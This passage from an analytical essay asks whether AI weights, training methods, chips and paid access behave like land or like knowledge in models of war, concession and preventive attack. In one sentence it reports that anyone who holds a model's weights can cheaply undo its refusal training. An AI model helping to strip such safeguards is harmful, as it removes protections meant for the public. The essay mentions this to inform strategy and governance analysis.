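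Fortification also makes the giver less willing to concede land. In the earlier game, each state started with half the land and state 1 took a slice of 0.02. If ceded land, once fortified, adds twice as much to state 1's chance of winning as it did there, state 2 will concede only about 0.0105. War still doesn't happen, provided that state 2 foresees the fortification. If it doesn't, it may concede too much.

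A state that cedes land can also lose the defences built on it. Much of Czechoslovakia's border fortification stood on the territory it had to give up in 1938, so the concession weakened the country far out of proportion to the area lost.

### Slow copying and the risk of war

The finding that sharing knowledge weakens the giver less than ceding land still holds when the knowledge is hard to copy. If anything, it is stronger, because the receiver gains less from the same concession. The exception is when the giver has to send its own experts. A state that lends an ally ten of its 50 experienced weapons designers has a fifth fewer for itself, just as it would have less land after ceding some.

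Copying also takes time, which can prevent a war, but only if the receiver's power grows gradually while it learns. The hypothetical cases below use the earlier condition for war over many years, with war destroying a tenth of the pie and δ = 0.95. In each case the receiver's chance of winning rises from 0.33 to 0.50, and war requires the value in that condition to exceed 0.1.

| How the receiver's chance rises | Largest value in the condition | Result |
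|---|---|---|
| All within one year | 0.128 | The giver fights at once |
| Evenly over two years | 0.106 | The giver fights at once |
| Evenly over three years | 0.086 | A peaceful deal exists |
| Evenly over five years | 0.048 | A peaceful deal exists |
| Not at all for four years, then all in the fifth | 0.048 at first, 0.128 in the fourth year | The giver waits, then attacks |

Better fighter aircraft probably resemble the gradual cases, because each improvement adds a little to an air force's strength. A first nuclear weapon is closer to the last case. Learning to build one brings little military benefit until the bomb works, so the years of learning only allow the giver more time to decide whether to attack. The United States had time to make that decision while China was finishing its bomb. Slow copying therefore doesn't remove the incentive to attack before a rival acquires a decisive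 weapon, but it may make that incentive last longer.

Whether the giver can enforce a deal by threatening withdrawal depends on how much of the benefit the receiver would retain. In the earlier example, the receiver would gain 0.3 by breaking its promise and lose 0.45 if the whole benefit of the concession disappeared. If it could keep a fraction r of that benefit without the giver's help, it would lose only 0.45 × (1 − r), so the threat works only if r is below a third. Libya would probably have been below that level, while Britain and China were far above it, so the prediction that a giver can't recover shared knowledge holds almost exactly for states like them.

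Improvement is the hardest of the three to measure. China went from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test in about three years, while the United States took seven and France took eight. Some of China's speed came from knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible, and MacKenzie and Spinardi suspect that tacit knowledge matters less at this second step. But a state that finishes its first weapon alone also builds the organisation it needs to develop the next one, which a state that bought a finished weapon may lack.

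The three measures therefore tend to move together. A receiver with many trained scientists can copy a technology at lower cost, keep more of it when help ends and improve it faster. The same technology may therefore behave like a pure design for that receiver but like borrowed land for a weaker state. Judging by Camacho and colleagues' patent data, leaders also share more with receivers that have many trained scientists, from which a giver would find it hardest to take anything back.

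## Are AI models more like land or like knowledge?

AI is several objects rather than one. A state that wanted to appease or reassure a rival could concede any of these:

- model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- training methods, the algorithms, code and skills that produce the weights
- chips, and the data centres that house them
- paid access to a model that somebody else runs.

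Model weights and methods are much like knowledge, while chips are much like land. Paid access is closer to a lease, because the provider can end it without using force.

| Object | Does the giver keep it? | Can the giver take it back? | Does it grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No | No, and newer models overtake them within months |
| Training methods | Yes | No | Yes, through further research |
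| Chips and data centres | No | Yes, by seizing or destroying them | No, they age |
| Paid access | Mostly, though each answer uses the provider's chips | Yes, by closing the account | Only while the provider keeps improving the model and selling it |

### Copying weights and methods

A model's weights come closer to the idealised design than any of the weapons discussed so far. They are a computer file, so a copy costs almost nothing and works as well as the original. Soviet designers had a detailed description of the American bomb but still had to repeat the calculations and experiments, whereas a state that copies a model's weights has a working model. It needs engineers who can run it, but not the people who trained it.

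The giver can't limit what the receiver does with the copy either. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that anyone who holds the weights can cheaply undo this training.

Training methods are harder to copy because part of the skill is tacit, and they also keep improving. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that the computation needed to train a model of a given quality was falling roughly threefold every year. A state that copies only the current methods will soon fall behind again.

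### Chips and access

Chips are rival goods, because a chip running one state's model can't run another's at the same moment. Outsiders can also count them roughly. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay from September 2025, explains that satellite images and other open sources give an estimate of a competitor's data-centre capacity, but that it is far harder to tell from a distance which algorithms are running there.

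Chips are also easy to find and attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating forms of sabotage that states might use against each other's AI programmes, ranging from cyberattacks and tampering with models to, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or chip supply chains.

Much of that supply chain is in Taiwan. In an undergraduate thesis, *How does uncertainty over a critical asset with the potential to change...*, Feng (2025) quotes an estimate that Taiwan makes 37% of the world's logic chips, the kind that do calculations. Other countries would need years to replace that capacity.

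A supplier can cut a state off from new chips. In 2020 the United States restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei of any goods made with American technology. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC relied on American equipment, so it could no longer make Huawei's advanced chips, and Huawei had to sell parts of its smartphone and server businesses. But an embargo doesn't remove the chips a state already has, which lose value only gradually as better ones appear elsewhere.

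Paid access is easier to withdraw because the customer never holds the weights or the chips. But the provider can't take back answers the customer has already received, and the customer may be able to train its own model on them.

### What copied weights are worth without chips

A state that copies a model's weights needs computing capacity to get much out of them. Suppose a state's strength is the quality of its models multiplied by the number of chips it can run them on. The leader has 100 chips and models of quality 3, and the follower has 40 chips and models of quality 1. Each state's chance of winning a war is its share of their combined strength.

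| What the leader concedes | Leader's strength | Follower's strength | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 40 | 0.88 |
| Its weights | 300 | 120 | 0.71 |
| 30 units of chips | 210 | 70 | 0.75 |
| Its weights and 30 units of chips | 210 | 210 | 0.50 |

Losing the weights alone sets the leader back about 17 percentage points and losing the chips alone about 13, but losing both sets it back 38. A leader that has lost its weights, whether by agreement or by theft, therefore has more reason to hold on to its chips.

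Like any technology that multiplies resources, model weights are worth more to a follower that has more chips than the leader. If the leader has 40 units of chips and the follower has 100, the leader's chance of winning falls from 0.55 to 0.29 when the follower copies the weights.

As training methods improve, a leader that shares its weights can rely less on destroying the receiver's data centres if the receiver turns hostile. Suppose an attack destroys 90% of a state's chips. If methods keep improving threefold a year, the surviving tenth will be enough after 2.1 years to train the model the state was about to train. By the delay condition from the discussion of force, a delay of that length is worth about a fifth of the stake. Rebuilding would shorten the delay, while losing the chips that researchers need for experiments would lengthen it, unless the state could learn better methods from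 abroad.

### How quickly a lead loses its value

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and the lag between the best closed models and the best of these open-weight models indicates how soon a leader's capabilities become available to everyone. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on its index of capabilities, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It was slightly wider than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

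The lag is longer for cyber capabilities, which matter more for war. According to a finding dated 16 October 2026 on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the top open-weight model in this area, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

If a rival will get the same capability in four months, a state that keeps its weights secret gains only a four-month lead. Under the delay condition, with a discount factor of 0.9 per year, that lead is worth about 3.5% of the stake, and a seven-month lead is worth about 6%. Few states would risk a major war for so little, unless the leading state could do something decisive in the meantime.

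The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap when outside companies host the open models incorrectly. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to reducing the gap to a single number because this hides which capabilities the models have.

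Epoch's figures compare published models, so they miss any models that developers keep for internal use. They also don't measure the gap between two states, since a state that trails in open-weight models may have better closed ones.

### Does a lead in AI compound?

Developers report that AI now does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic says its Claude models write 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it released a preview of its coding tool, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. A chart from OpenAI, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. These figures measure how much developers use AI, not how much it speeds up their research. The Decoder reported that six AI models made only small contributions when the evaluation group METR asked them to speed up the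 training of a small language model that people had already optimised heavily. A rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that the feedback loops between better AI and faster AI research are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

How much a lead grows depends on the strength of the loop. If a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring a further 4%, which brings a further 1.6%, and so on, the total improvement is about 17%, so the loop enlarges a lead by only a limited amount. If each improvement instead brought a further one at least as large, the total would grow without limit. Under the many-year condition, which compares today's chances of winning with those many years ahead, a lead of four months could then become a reason for war.

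The open-weight lag widened only slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, which is weak evidence that leads don't yet grow in this way. But open-weight developers can learn from the leaders, so the lag would probably stay short even if the leaders' research were speeding up a little.

### Could a rival's lead provoke an attack?

Delaney argues that it could, for the reason Fearon gave in 1995. He considers a state that is about to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before anyone else:

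1. That state may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a position in which other countries can no longer meaningfully constrain it. It might outgrow the rest of the world, invent new weapons or find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Delaney puts the chance of this above 50%.
2. Other states normally punish a broken treaty by withdrawing trade and military cooperation, but they can't punish a state in that position.
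3. Any promise it makes beforehand is therefore worth little, and its rivals may prefer to attack while they still can.

Delaney stresses that rivals could accept a foreign superintelligence if they knew its owner would share the benefits and leave them alone. They might attack because nobody can guarantee this.

This argument requires a modest lead to grow into an overwhelming one that a later war could not undo. It doesn't require the technology to be non-rival, and easy copying would weaken it, because a competitor that can steal the leader's weights and learn its methods is never far behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions writers who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived for this reason.

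*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will disable a rival's threatening AI project rather than wait, and that this prospect will deter everyone from bidding for dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that such deterrence could become dangerously unstable if AI projects become hard to sabotage secretly, because states would then have only the threat of missile strikes left.

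Critics mostly attack the first step. One reader who had looked into the question told Delaney that superintelligence in one country's hands had less than a 10% chance of producing a decisive advantage, because almost none of the proposed weapons would reliably stop a nuclear state from retaliating. Another expected rivals to see advanced AI mainly as a harmless commercial product, whose military uses would spread as gradually as those of computers did. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon himself thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, takes the opposite view.

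Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that states would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it's hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast, since the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out what affects the danger of an attack. Patell and Guest place the two among those who think an attack least likely.

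AI also makes Fearon's other explanation for war, private information, more relevant. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so both sides might expect to win. Delaney agrees and suggests more openness about what leading models can do. But he admits this could backfire if a state learned its rival was further ahead than it had thought.

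### Can the leading state promise restraint?

Patell and Guest look for promises of restraint that a worried rival could believe. They define restraint as the United States not threatening other states' survival, even if its AI made that easy. In this version of the reassurance case, the rising state keeps the source of its power and limits only how it uses it.

They see two main obstacles. A penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. A government's intentions can also change, either because new people take office or because those already there give in to the temptations of great power.

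One proposal relies on chips being rival goods that are easy to seize. The United States would keep a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival country, the host could seize or destroy them. Weights wouldn't work as a hostage because their owner could lose one copy and still use another. The United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. The harder problem is how many chips to place abroad, since a stock large enough to restrain a much richer future United States may be politically impossible now.

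Another proposal is to build AI systems that can't or won't help to attack other states. But AI systems help to develop their successors, so each one would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same limits, which Patell and Guest expect to be extremely hard to achieve. Rivals would also want proof that no secret systems existed, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing capacity across the United States. Weapons that AI had helped to invent could still be used without it.

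They also suggest more modest steps, such as writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how a model should behave and giving Congress more control over first strikes. They expect none of these to be enough alone.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that no realistic commitment can change states' incentives when their survival is at stake. Patell and Guest largely accept this for the worst case, in which rivals are sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would use it against them. But real governments are likely to be less certain. Suppose a rival sees an 80% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States is on track to get it, and a 50% chance that it would abuse it. Together these make a 28% chance of abuse. If the rival would attack at anything above 20%, lowering its estimate that the United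 States would abuse the advantage to 30% would be enough to prevent an attack, because the overall chance would fall to about 17%. If the rival were certain of the first two, that estimate would have to fall to 20% or less.

### Formal models of preventive attack over AI

Few formal models allow one state to attack another's AI programme. Neither side can attack in Stafford and Trager's model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses "preemption" to mean developing the technology first, and concludes that states will race even if the technology could destroy them.

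Patell and Guest's appendices come closer, with games adapted from Fearon and Powell. In these games, State A is on its way to a decisive advantage, and only A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive.

1. A chooses a signal that costs it m.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. War costs each side c.
3. If B doesn't attack, A gains the advantage and decides whether to use it against B. If it does, B loses V_B, which is more than c. An aggressive A gains V_D, and a restrained A gains nothing.

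In the games, if A loses m only when it breaks its promise, peace is possible as long as m is at least V_D, because even an aggressive A then keeps its word. If A loses m whatever it does later, B learns nothing from the signal. With V_D = 100 and c = 20, for example, a restrained A would accept a loss of up to 20 to avoid war, but an aggressive A would accept up to 120, because it expects to profit afterwards.

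Under their payoffs, B's decision also depends heavily on whether Delaney or his readers are right about the chance of a decisive advantage. Let V_B = 100 and c = 20, and suppose that A sends no signal. B should attack if the chance of a decisive advantage, times the chance that A is aggressive, is above 0.2. At Delaney's minimum of 50%, B attacks if it thinks A is more than 40% likely to be aggressive. At his reader's 10%, B never attacks. But if B could use a cyberattack with c = 5, it would attack even at 10%, provided it thought A was more than 50% likely to be aggressive.

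In the games, an attack ends A's programme for good. If it only delayed A by two years, B would avoid about a fifth of its expected loss. With a 50% chance of a decisive advantage and a 40% chance that A is aggressive, B would accept a loss of only about 4 from attacking, instead of 20.

Feng's thesis models a conflict over the chip industry instead. China proposes how to divide control of it, and Taiwan accepts or fights. If Taiwan fights, the United States decides whether to join, which raises Taiwan's chance of winning from p to p′. War also destroys part of the industry's future value. A fraction r of it survives if the United States stays out and a smaller fraction r′ if it joins. If the United States wants the same outcome as Taiwan, it joins when its cost of war is below

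(p′ − p) + (r′p′ − rp)A,

where A is the expected future value of the industry. The last term measures how much of that value American intervention would protect.

Feng finds that a wider war becomes more likely as the industry's expected value rises. But if that value is extremely high, China prefers to avoid war because it has too much to lose. When only Taiwan knows the true value, it rejects low offers even if the industry is worth little, hoping to draw the United States in. The United States therefore ignores these rejections and relies on its prior beliefs.

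Feng's formula also shows how the fragility of chip factories affects the danger. Suppose American help raises Taiwan's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.6, and 80% of the chip industry's value survives if the United States stays out. If 50% survives when the United States joins, raising the industry's value, A, from 1 to 5 raises the highest cost the United States will accept from 0.36 to 0.60. If only 30% survives, the same change lowers that cost from 0.24 to 0, so a more valuable industry makes intervention less likely.

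The thesis treats future power as a payoff and allows only one offer, so it doesn't show one concession leading to a series of further demands. Neither its model nor Patell and Guest's lets the weaker state copy the leader's work instead of fighting, although copying may cost it far less than a war.
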